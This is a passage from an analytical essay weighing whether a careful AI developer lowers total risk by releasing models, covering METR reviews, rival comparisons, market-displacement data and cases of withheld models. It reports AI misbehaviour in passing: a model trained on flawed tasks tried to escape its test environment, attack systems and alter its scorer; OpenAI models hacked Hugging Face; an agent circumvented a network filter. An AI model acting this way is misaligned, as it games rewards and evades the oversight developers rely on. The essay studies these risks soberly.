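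METR has reviewed parts of this reasoning several times, and it has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusion while doubting the argument for it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, and METR accepted the rating but questioned some of the evidence. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research, and Anthropic planned revisions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report. They describe their review as fairly lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. Mowshowitz sums up METR's position in a heading as questioning the method but affirming that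 the risk is low.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. People with good access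 and no product to sell had also underestimated the acceleration, so the report's error need not have been self-serving.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company to be a real check, because some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, the group works in a building that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR disclosed the first two facts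 itself, and it does not accept payment from the companies. It has also repeatedly criticized Anthropic's arguments, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply go along with the company, but it can't see what Anthropic chooses not to show.

### Judging a rival

A developer has no such access to its competitors. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) set out three steps a company would have to complete before relaxing its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. A developer that keeps its safeguards in place but releases a model because a rival's would be less safe needs to make much the same judgements.

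The careful developer has to establish what the rival's model can do. Published scores may be incomplete, exaggerated or incompatible with the developer's own tests. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it could not determine whether even its own model had crossed the weapons threshold. A developer that overrates a rival's model will overestimate the harm that model could do, and may treat a weak product as a threat that justifies releasing its own model.

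The careful developer also has to judge the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some of these secret for commercial or security reasons, and watching a model's behaviour won't reveal everything its developer did before release. A rival may use different training methods that work just as well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, let alone someone else's. If the developer misjudges the rival, it will probably be by assuming that safeguards it can't see don't exist.

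Finally, the developer has to estimate how its decision changes the total risk, which depends on how much the two models' dangers overlap or add to each other. Williams and colleagues found that companies do not explain in their frameworks how they would carry out any of these steps.

The comparison makes this harder because the rival's model may not exist yet. The developer can test a competitor's current product, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it has to forecast the abilities and safeguards of the next one. xAI's fall and Meta's rise in the index suggest that a company's current level of care is an uncertain guide to its next model.

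Honest mistakes could go in either direction, but Williams and colleagues warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. Commercial pressure can strengthen both errors, and even small errors of this kind can change the decision. Suppose a developer believes that its model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has 10%, when the true figures are 4% and 8%. The developer thinks its release must displace about 18% of the rival's risk to break even, but the true figure is about 48%. If the release displaces 30%, the developer will calculate that total risk falls from 10% to 8.9%, when it actually rises from 8% to 9.4%.

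The developer could check its comparison by asking whether the release would still look worthwhile if its model were twice as dangerous as it thinks and the rival's somewhat safer. It could also have someone with no stake in the release make the comparison. Neither check will help much with a danger that nobody can measure, but both would expose a decision that rests on a small estimated difference in the developer's favor.

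### When a large difference is enough

The best defence of the safety-gap premise is that large differences in care are visible even when exact risks are not. A developer that can't tell a 2% chance from a 3% one can still see that a rival publishes no framework, runs few tests and lets no outsiders in. Anthropic gave METR weeks of access to internal data, while DeepSeek had neither signed the 2024 Seoul commitments on safety frameworks nor published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their comparison. A rival may do more than it discloses, but it is reasonable to expect some difference in risk. Because the arithmetic depends mainly on the ratio between the two risks, a rough belief that one's own model is several times safer can be enough.

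There is also some direct evidence that care in training changes what a model does. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them. It found that more than 10% of the tasks in use involved cheating, were broken or had faulty settings. It then trained a model on 80 tasks in which cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and alter the program that scored it. The same model before this training did nothing comparably dangerous, and neither did the models on sale. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the bad tasks were far more concentrated than in ordinary training. Still, the result suggests that a developer that cleans up its training will get a safer model than one that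 doesn't. The review also shows that Anthropic had been training on many faulty tasks before it checked them.

This defence works best against a careless rival and is much weaker against a close competitor. The visible gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is one percentage point on frameworks and 0.38 points on the index, OpenAI leads on risk assessment, and each company has done better on some behavioural tests. A developer can't use DeepSeek's failing grade to show that its own model is safer than OpenAI's.

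How much a developer's care improves safety also depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are far too hard for those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. People who agree about every grade and test result can therefore disagree about how much safer the careful developer's model is, because they disagree about whether the developer's precautions address the danger that matters.

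Suppose there is a 90% chance that today's methods work when a developer applies them carefully. If they work, the careful developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 10% chance. If they don't work for anyone, each model has a 50% chance. Overall, the careful developer's chance is 5.9% and the rival's is 14%, so the rival's model is less than two and a half times as likely to cause a catastrophe, compared with ten times if the methods work. If the models fail independently within each case, the displacement needed for release to lower the total risk rises from 9%, when the methods are certain to work, to 29%. If the chance that the methods fail is 25%, the displacement needed is about 51%.

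## Does a release replace the rival's model or add to it?

A safer model lowers the total risk only to the extent that it replaces a more dangerous one. The world usually gets both the careful developer's model and the rival's, although the comparative argument can sound as if it will get only one. A rival that has paid to train a model has little reason to stop selling it when a safer one appears, though it may cut the price or add features. If the rival has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model.

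Two of the premises are in tension. The argument needs a rival that will release its model whatever the careful developer does, but the more determined the rival is, the less a competing release will change its plans. The release can still leave the rival with fewer users or less money, but how much that helps depends on the kind of harm.

### Which risks add up

Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and one company already sells a model that would provide it. According to Williams and colleagues, releasing a second such model would leave the danger unchanged only if the terrorist knew about the first, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist may pick a well-known model over a more dangerous one, or struggle to run an open model on their own hardware. Two models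 with different strengths may also help them more than either would alone.

Williams and colleagues were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards to match a rival's. By contrast, a safer model adds little to the risk of misuse if its safeguards hold, even when all three conditions fail. But it doesn't remove much of that risk either. A terrorist who can't get help from the safer model can go back to the laxer one, while the customers who switch are mostly people who never wanted a weapon, so the rival could lose half its customers and keep nearly all the dangerous ones.

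Displacing the rival's model does much more to reduce harm from accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice or encouraging someone to kill themselves, because that harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose the rival's model seriously harms 10 users in every million and the careful developer's harms 2. If the careful developer's model attracts 10 million users, it will harm 20 of them, but it will prevent 10 cases for every million who would otherwise have used the rival's model. The release therefore reduces harm if more than a fifth of its users would otherwise have used the rival's model. Someone who uses both models counts only for the share of their use that moved from the rival's.

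Taking customers from the rival does less to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI. If two models each have a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control catastrophe and fail independently, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse, which could raise the risk further. A misaligned model may need only one good opportunity, which it can find inside its developer's own systems, so a rival that loses a tenth of its customers may be almost as dangerous as before.

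### What a release can take from a rival

The most direct evidence on whether a new model takes customers from its competitors comes from *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025). It uses daily data from January to April 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competing models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta. Two Google models gained users quickly without visibly taking them from other models.

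The study is old and covers only part of the market. OpenRouter's customers do a lot of programming and role-play, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Total traffic also grew about fivefold during the period, so a competitor whose use held steady may have missed out on growth. Still, the only clear displacement Fradkin found was of Anthropic's own older model. A release that mostly displaces the developer's own older model replaces a model that has a longer record with a newer, more capable one, and leaves the risk from the rival's model about the same.

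Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, about 79% of the firms that paid Anthropic in January 2026 also paid OpenAI. Both companies lost about 4% of their business customers a month, and Ramp concluded that firms were adding Anthropic, not switching to it. The overlap is stronger evidence for this than the equal losses. About 36% of firms were paying OpenAI, so roughly 1.5% of all firms left it each month, and some of them could have gone to Anthropic, whose share of firms rose 2.8 points.

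The spring figures are the best evidence for displacement. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported that OpenAI fell 1.5 points in February, the largest monthly fall Ramp had yet seen for any AI model company, while Anthropic gained 4.9. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that in April Anthropic rose 3.8 points to 34.4% of firms and OpenAI fell 2.9 points to 32.3%. The share of firms paying for any AI rose by only 0.2 points, so new buyers can't account for Anthropic's gain. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Even then, 52% of the firms using either company were using both.

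OpenAI later recovered. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) relays Ramp's comparison of October 2026 with a year earlier, in which Anthropic's share of firms nearly tripled, from 16.6% to 44.8%, while OpenAI's was 40.6% both times. These levels are higher than Ramp's spring figures, apparently because Ramp changed its estimates, so the two sets aren't comparable. OpenAI's share might have grown without Anthropic, but we can't tell from Ramp's data.

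There is even less evidence that careful developers' models replace those of careless developers. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), only 5.8% of the firms that spent money on AI in June used the platforms through which companies typically get open and Chinese models. Of those firms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) describes a survey by the technology vendor F5, which found that organisations use seven AI models on average and that 52% of organisations chain several together. An organisation that already uses several models can easily add another without dropping any.

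A rival can lose market share while its sales grow. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of large companies' use of language models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%. But heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that spending on those models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over the last part of that period. Together these figures suggest that OpenAI's sales grew, since a quarter of $8.4 billion is more than half of $3.5 billion. This is only a rough comparison, because Menlo's shares measure use, not money. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) also points out that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and surveyed only 150 decision-makers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, likewise found that Anthropic and Google gained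 at OpenAI's expense while spending on all three grew strongly.

A release can also cost a rival money without taking any of its customers, by forcing it to charge less. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge for a given quality, even if nobody switches to them. Lower prices might increase use of the rival's model, which would be bad for safety. *State of AI* (2026), based on OpenRouter data, suggests the effect would be small, since models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and Fradkin notes that measuring how demand responds to price would require observing price changes for the same model.

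A careful developer's success could also make it harder for a competitor to pay for its next model. Freedom Bunker relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called OpenAI "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO". That is one investor's view of a stock market listing, and OpenAI said that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter.

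Customer counts may understate these effects because revenue is so concentrated. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A release that won over a few of the heaviest spenders could greatly reduce a rival's revenue while barely changing the share of firms that buy from it. Losing revenue might not make the rival safer, though, since it might cut safety spending first.

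**Computing power.** When chips are scarce, capacity that a careful developer rents isn't available to anyone else, but the developer may be renting it from a rival. In May, Ramp reported that Claude's users were facing outages and usage limits, and that a deal with SpaceX would temporarily relieve Anthropic's shortage. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave SpaceXAI a failing grade under its older name, xAI. If SpaceX would otherwise have used the capacity to train Grok, the deal held back a less careful developer. If the capacity was spare, Anthropic was giving money to that developer's parent company.

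**Staff and government contracts.** A strong product helps the careful developer recruit researchers, who then can't work for the rival. But a single release probably changes few researchers' minds about where to work, and they could also join because of models the company hasn't released. Government contracts could displace a rival more completely, because an agency that chooses one supplier for a sensitive system keeps all other suppliers' models out of it. Winning such contracts depends on politics as well as safety, and Ramp notes that even business customers have turned against OpenAI or Anthropic over their policy stances.

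A careful developer may become the default for sensitive work, because customers may prefer one where mistakes have serious consequences. In a 2024 Menlo survey that Willison (2024) quotes, companies changing models cited security and safety as a reason (46%) slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%). *State of AI* found that expensive proprietary models kept the critical work, while customers who cared about cost moved high-volume jobs to cheap open models.

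Replacing a model is slow once a company has built it into a working product. Marshall's *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026) reports an October survey by VentureBeat in which 47% of respondents said their company had changed the model in a live system during the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering work and 36% needed more than a month. Ramp calls the cost of switching minimal, and Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that contracts do little to tie customers down. Both can be right, because a company can easily buy access to another model and still find it hard to rebuild its product around it. A careful developer whose model is adopted first could therefore keep a rival out of hospitals or power companies for years, but a rival's model is just as hard to remove if it is adopted first.

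### How much displacement is enough

In the running example, with risks of 2% and 10%, a release has to remove about 18% of the rival's risk to break even. Ramp's October figures give a rough idea of whether a release could do that. In those figures, 56.8% of firms paid for some kind of AI and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at most 16.2% paid Anthropic but not OpenAI. If all of those firms would have paid OpenAI had Anthropic not existed, Anthropic has taken about 29% of the business customers OpenAI would otherwise have had. If none of them would have, it has taken none. This range is for everything Anthropic sells, and one new model would presumably have a much smaller effect. It also ignores firms that pay both companies but use OpenAI less than they otherwise would.

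The risk from the rival's model won't necessarily fall in proportion to the customers the rival loses, because some of that risk comes from the rival's internal use of the model. The table shows how many customers the rival would have to lose in the running example for the release to break even.

| Share of the rival's risk that depends on its customers | Customers the rival must lose |
|---|---|
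| All of it | 18% |
| Half | 37% |
| A quarter | 73% |
| A tenth | More than it has |

If half of OpenAI's risk depended on its customers, even the 29% ceiling would fall short. A release could make up the difference by leaving the rival with less money or computing power, but those effects take time and mostly reduce the danger from the rival's later models.

### When models share flaws

These calculations assume that the two models fail independently. They might instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if only one of them is released. If the careful developer's model also has a 1% risk of its own and the rival's has 9%, their totals are still about 2% and 10%. Releasing the careful developer's model alongside the rival's then adds only the 1% risk of its own, because the rival's model would have caused the shared catastrophe anyway. The displacement needed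 to break even drops from 18% to about 10%.

The same flaw limits how much good the release can do. If the flaw's chance of causing a catastrophe is 10% instead of 1%, the total risk is 10.9% for the careful developer's model and 18.1% for the rival's, which makes the careful developer's model less than twice as safe instead of five times as safe. The release still needs only about 10% displacement to break even, but replacing the rival's model completely cuts the total risk by only two fifths instead of four fifths.

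Models can share a weakness and still fail separately. If nobody's training methods work, both models may have bad aims but act on them at different times and places. The second model then adds to the danger, and the safety gap between them is also narrower, as in the earlier example where today's methods might fail for everyone.

### When a little displacement is enough

Defenders of the comparative argument can accept all this and still have a good reply. A release can reduce the total risk even if the rival keeps its model available and loses few customers, as long as the safety gap is wide enough. If the careful developer's model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has 10%, the release breaks even when it cuts the rival's risk by about 4.5%. Taking one in ten of the rival's customers would be enough, even if only half of the rival's risk depended on how many customers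 it had.

They can also argue that figures like Ramp's miss most of the displacement. Few American firms use open or Chinese models, perhaps because good models from more careful developers are available. If so, the careful developers have kept firms from ever becoming customers of the careless ones.

That is plausible for careful developers as a group, but it is a much weaker defence of a single company's release, because a firm that can't buy Anthropic's newest model can still buy an older one or one of OpenAI's. Most of Anthropic's customers already pay OpenAI. Users of the cheapest models are also hard to win over with an expensive one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading American labs accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter traffic by July 2026, although their total use was still rising.

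The reply works best against a rival that is much less careful but sells to the same customers. SpaceXAI may be the closest example. It has a failing safety grade, and Kharazian expects it to join OpenAI and Anthropic in a three-way race, partly because its coding tools are popular. A better Claude model could plausibly take 5% or 10% of the customers SpaceXAI would otherwise have had. But the share of firms paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, when Anthropic also gained customers. For now a release could at most slow SpaceXAI's growth, and it isn't possible to tell from Ramp's figures whether Claude is already doing that.

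## What a developer loses by holding a model back

A developer whose release would take few customers from a careless rival can still argue that it would lose too much by waiting, because its influence over the industry depends on staying near the frontier and it loses some of that influence with each model it holds back. This fifth premise is the easiest to test, because developers have held models back several times since 2019 and some of the consequences are visible.

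| Model | What the developer did | For how long | What it could still offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Published smaller versions first | Nine months | The smaller versions |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Used it mainly for safety research | Most of a year | Nothing |
| Mythos-class models (Anthropic, 2026) | Gave access only to selected partners | Four months | Its other Claude models |
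| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Shelved a planned release | No end date given | GPT-6 Astra |
| Next generation of Claude (Anthropic, 2026) | Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | All its current models |

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

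Others caught up in about six months. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's caution therefore gained a few months at most, but it doesn't appear to have hurt the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July, when the full model was still unpublished. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, though, so it had no revenue to lose.

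Anthropic gave up much more in 2022. It trained its first Claude model that spring. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Claude went on sale to the public in March 2023, and ChatGPT had far more ordinary users for years afterwards.

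When Anthropic decided to hold its model back, nobody could have known how much it would lose. Even OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT as a research preview, did not expect the response it got. A developer loses little from most delays, but it may occasionally lose a whole market, and it can't tell in advance which delays will do that.

Yet Anthropic stayed at the frontier despite losing the consumer market. By October 2026, more of the American firms that Ramp tracks were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Since holding its model back in 2022, Anthropic has also had the largest stock market listing on record. A late start therefore does not always shut a developer out for good.

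### Mythos

By 2026 Anthropic had a large business to put at risk. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of its lead by keeping its Mythos-class models off general sale from February to June, though selected partners had access from April.

Anthropic kept its customers while it held Mythos back. In April, when hardly anyone could use the model, the company overtook OpenAI among Ramp's firms. Anthropic says its revenue run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) rose from over $30 billion in early April to over $47 billion in May.

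Anthropic's revenue also grew much faster in the quarter when Mythos was mostly restricted than in the quarter after it went on sale. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Together these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, which is about two and a half times as much.

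Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring doesn't show that restricting a model is good for business. Other Claude models earned the money, and revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter to other causes: customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's newest models came with awkward data-retention terms, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. The figures show only that withholding one model need not ruin a company that has others to sell.

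Anthropic may also have sacrificed less than it appears. It was short of computing power that spring and would have struggled to offer everyone a new model, so some of the revenue it seems to have given up was probably never available. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

It is harder to tell what happened to Anthropic's lead. Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers, but its own researchers could still use the model and build on it. The company lost feedback from ordinary users, some revenue, and the prestige of having the best model on the market. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter as a rough patch for Claude's quality compared with its rivals, but he doesn't blame the spring delay.

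### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further over the summer, pausing some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later.

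The next case lasted longer. In late September, after an agent in training had got around a network filter, OpenAI announced a broad pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools. On 28 September it halted the planned release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case so far of a large developer withholding a finished model because of how the model behaved, whereas with Mythos, Anthropic was mainly worried about what people might do with it.

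OpenAI's rivals released models while it waited. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

A matching loss at OpenAI is hard to find. The company reported that its revenue grew quickly through the summer pauses, and its share of Ramp's firms in October was no lower than a year earlier. Investors who hesitated to fund it in November had several possible reasons, including falling AI share prices, and nobody outside the company can say how much the shelved model mattered.

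OpenAI probably lost little by shelving GPT-6.1 because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. If GPT-6.1 would have taken most of its customers from GPT-6, much as Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took customers from its predecessor, OpenAI lost only the extra money those customers would have spent on a better model, plus whatever it would have won from rivals. A developer that holds back its only model loses everything the model would have earned.

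### Delaying a model that does not exist yet

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a model it had not begun to train. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

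How much a six-week delay matters depends on the size of the lead. It is about half of a three-month lead over another American company. WPXI reports that Amodei puts Chinese developers six to 12 months behind, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. According to CA23, Anthropic's lead is likely to be less than a month, and if that is right, the delay has already used up all of it.

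Anthropic has reduced the loss in some ways. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) points out that the company still sells its current models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei also acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research has continued and will recover some of the lost time.

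Reassigning staff may set a developer back more than the delay itself. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Unless the company moves them back, they still won't be improving the next model's abilities in January.

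A developer that delays training also has to keep paying for computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which it expects in December. Six weeks would then cost about $4.3 billion, whether or not Anthropic was training a frontier model. The company could use the chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments, so it wouldn't waste all of that money. But a developer that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing has a growing reason not to delay its largest training runs.

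The delay also postpones any revenue from the new model. If the model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, six weeks without it would cost about $1.6 billion at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so that loss would be a little over 1% of its cash.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that the delay cost the company little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The prospectus of 26 October had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one, so the share price already reflected part of the cost.

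The blogger's larger complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. The company alone decides when it has done enough. He believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but it is less clear how much of the delay was for alignment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic explained the delay in the prospectus as protection against the theft of its model weights. Amodei's essay added alignment as a reason a month later.

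A day before the essay, Google DeepMind credited the latest jump in Gemini's abilities to AI's role in improving itself. Hours after the essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Neither company appears to have responded with its own delay that week.

### Does influence go with the lead?

The fifth premise is about influence, which a developer could keep while losing money. Even Amodei thinks the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

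In September, for example, OpenAI copied a responsible practice from a company that was not clearly ahead of it. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. On Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI that quarter, and OpenAI had just released a model that impressed people. Mowshowitz thinks both have since fallen short of the full access they described.

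Holding back can also win a developer influence, if people believe the sacrifice is real. Amodei cited the delay in arguing for a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Congress is probably more likely to listen to a company that has imposed a shorter wait on itself. Sceptics can see the delay as self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that rules written around the largest labs let those labs shut out everyone else. A delay that outsiders could check would ease some of that suspicion and so win the company more influence.

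Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely these harms are. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and thinks the rest of the industry must join in. However, Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had already delayed a training run on its own.

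### Between release and surrender

In all five of these cases, the developer delayed or restricted a model and was still competing afterward. None of them fits the choice that people who use the comparative argument often describe, between releasing the model and leaving the field to someone worse. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages and kept selling GPT-6 while it held back GPT-6.1. Anthropic gave Mythos to people who would use it to defend computer systems, did safety research on the first Claude, and put off training the next one.

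Different partial restrictions reduce different risks. Giving a model only to vetted customers greatly reduces the risk of misuse but does much less to reduce the risk from misalignment, since the developer's own staff and agents still use the model and the vetted customers may run it inside important systems. Restricting the model to safety research takes it away from those customers and, if the developer keeps to the restriction, prevents its use in building a stronger model, but the model can still escape or sabotage the research.

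Delaying training is the only one of these options that removes all risk from the model while the delay lasts, because the model doesn't exist yet. It also sacrifices the most research, since the developer can't learn from a system it hasn't built. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on future ones is an intermediate option. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work qualifies.

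Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the model. In the running example, a release that displaces half of the rival's risk leaves a total risk of 6.9%. Suppose that waiting four months halves the risk from the developer's own model to 1%, but the developer also loses customers and influence, so its release displaces less of the rival's risk. The delay still lowers the total risk as long as the release displaces more than about 40% of the rival's risk, which is a fifth less than the original half.

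If waiting only cuts the developer's own risk from 2% to 1.8%, the release has to displace more than about 48%, and almost any loss of influence cancels the gain. So a developer should be able to say what it will do with the time. Anthropic had a fairly good answer for Mythos, because it was building stronger safeguards against hacking and released the models when those safeguards were ready. The question is harder to answer when alignment is unconfirmed, since nobody knows which four months of work would halve the risk. But a developer can't use that uncertainty to show that waiting is pointless unless it admits the same uncertainty about the risk of releasing.

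This example ignores the risk during the wait. The rival's model is on sale for those four months with nothing to displace it, and the careful developer may be using its own model internally. Four months matter little if the danger builds up slowly over many years, but they matter a great deal if the rival is about to release something far more dangerous.

### Longer delays, and developers that are behind

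Defenders of the fifth premise can reply, with good reason, that most of these developers held back when they had little to lose. GPT-2 earned nothing. Mythos was one product among several at a company that was short of chips. OpenAI had another flagship to sell, and Anthropic announced its latest delay eleven days after a listing that raised $81 billion. Developers that would have lost a lot by waiting presumably released their models, so a list of developers that held back makes waiting look less damaging than it usually is.

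A developer might also lose far more per week from a long delay than from a short one. With a three-month lead, it can wait six weeks and still be ahead. If it waits a year, it falls behind, and its best customers and researchers then have a reason to leave. As AI does more of the work of building AI, the gap could keep widening after the developer resumes, because its rivals' better models would help them move faster. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as claiming in its prospectus that its business will lose to rivals unless it automates AI development. Anthropic had reasons to sound ambitious because it was trying to sell shares, but if the claim is even partly true, a long pause in training would hurt it much more than releasing a product late.

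If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in a year, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year ago. Some of the safety work might take much longer than six weeks. Karnofsky thinks the strongest security could require a pause of years, and we can't tell from any of the cases since 2019 how much of its lead a developer would keep after a pause that long.

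Going public may make long delays harder for Anthropic. Its directors have to weigh shareholders' interests against its public-benefit purpose, and it has warned investors that the two may conflict. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders' special shares will let them largely run the company indefinitely. They could therefore accept losses that other shareholders would not, though the company would still have to keep paying for its chips.

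A developer that is behind has no lead to absorb a delay. If it has one model, little cash and investors waiting for revenue, a four-month delay might put it out of business. The closest recorded case is the first Claude, which Anthropic held back in 2022, when it was a young company with no product. Anthropic recovered, but it had raised $580 million that spring, which let it wait, and there is no list of the startups that waited and then ran out of money.

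That developer also has less influence to protect. Suppose it could lower the risk from a rival only from 10% to 9.9%, through its example or its customers. If its own model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing it to keep that influence raises the total risk from 10% to 11.7%. Holding back might well bankrupt the developer, and its staff and investors would have good reason to object. But for everyone else, the bankruptcy would be a smaller loss than the risk from releasing the model.

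## Whether a release makes rivals faster or less careful

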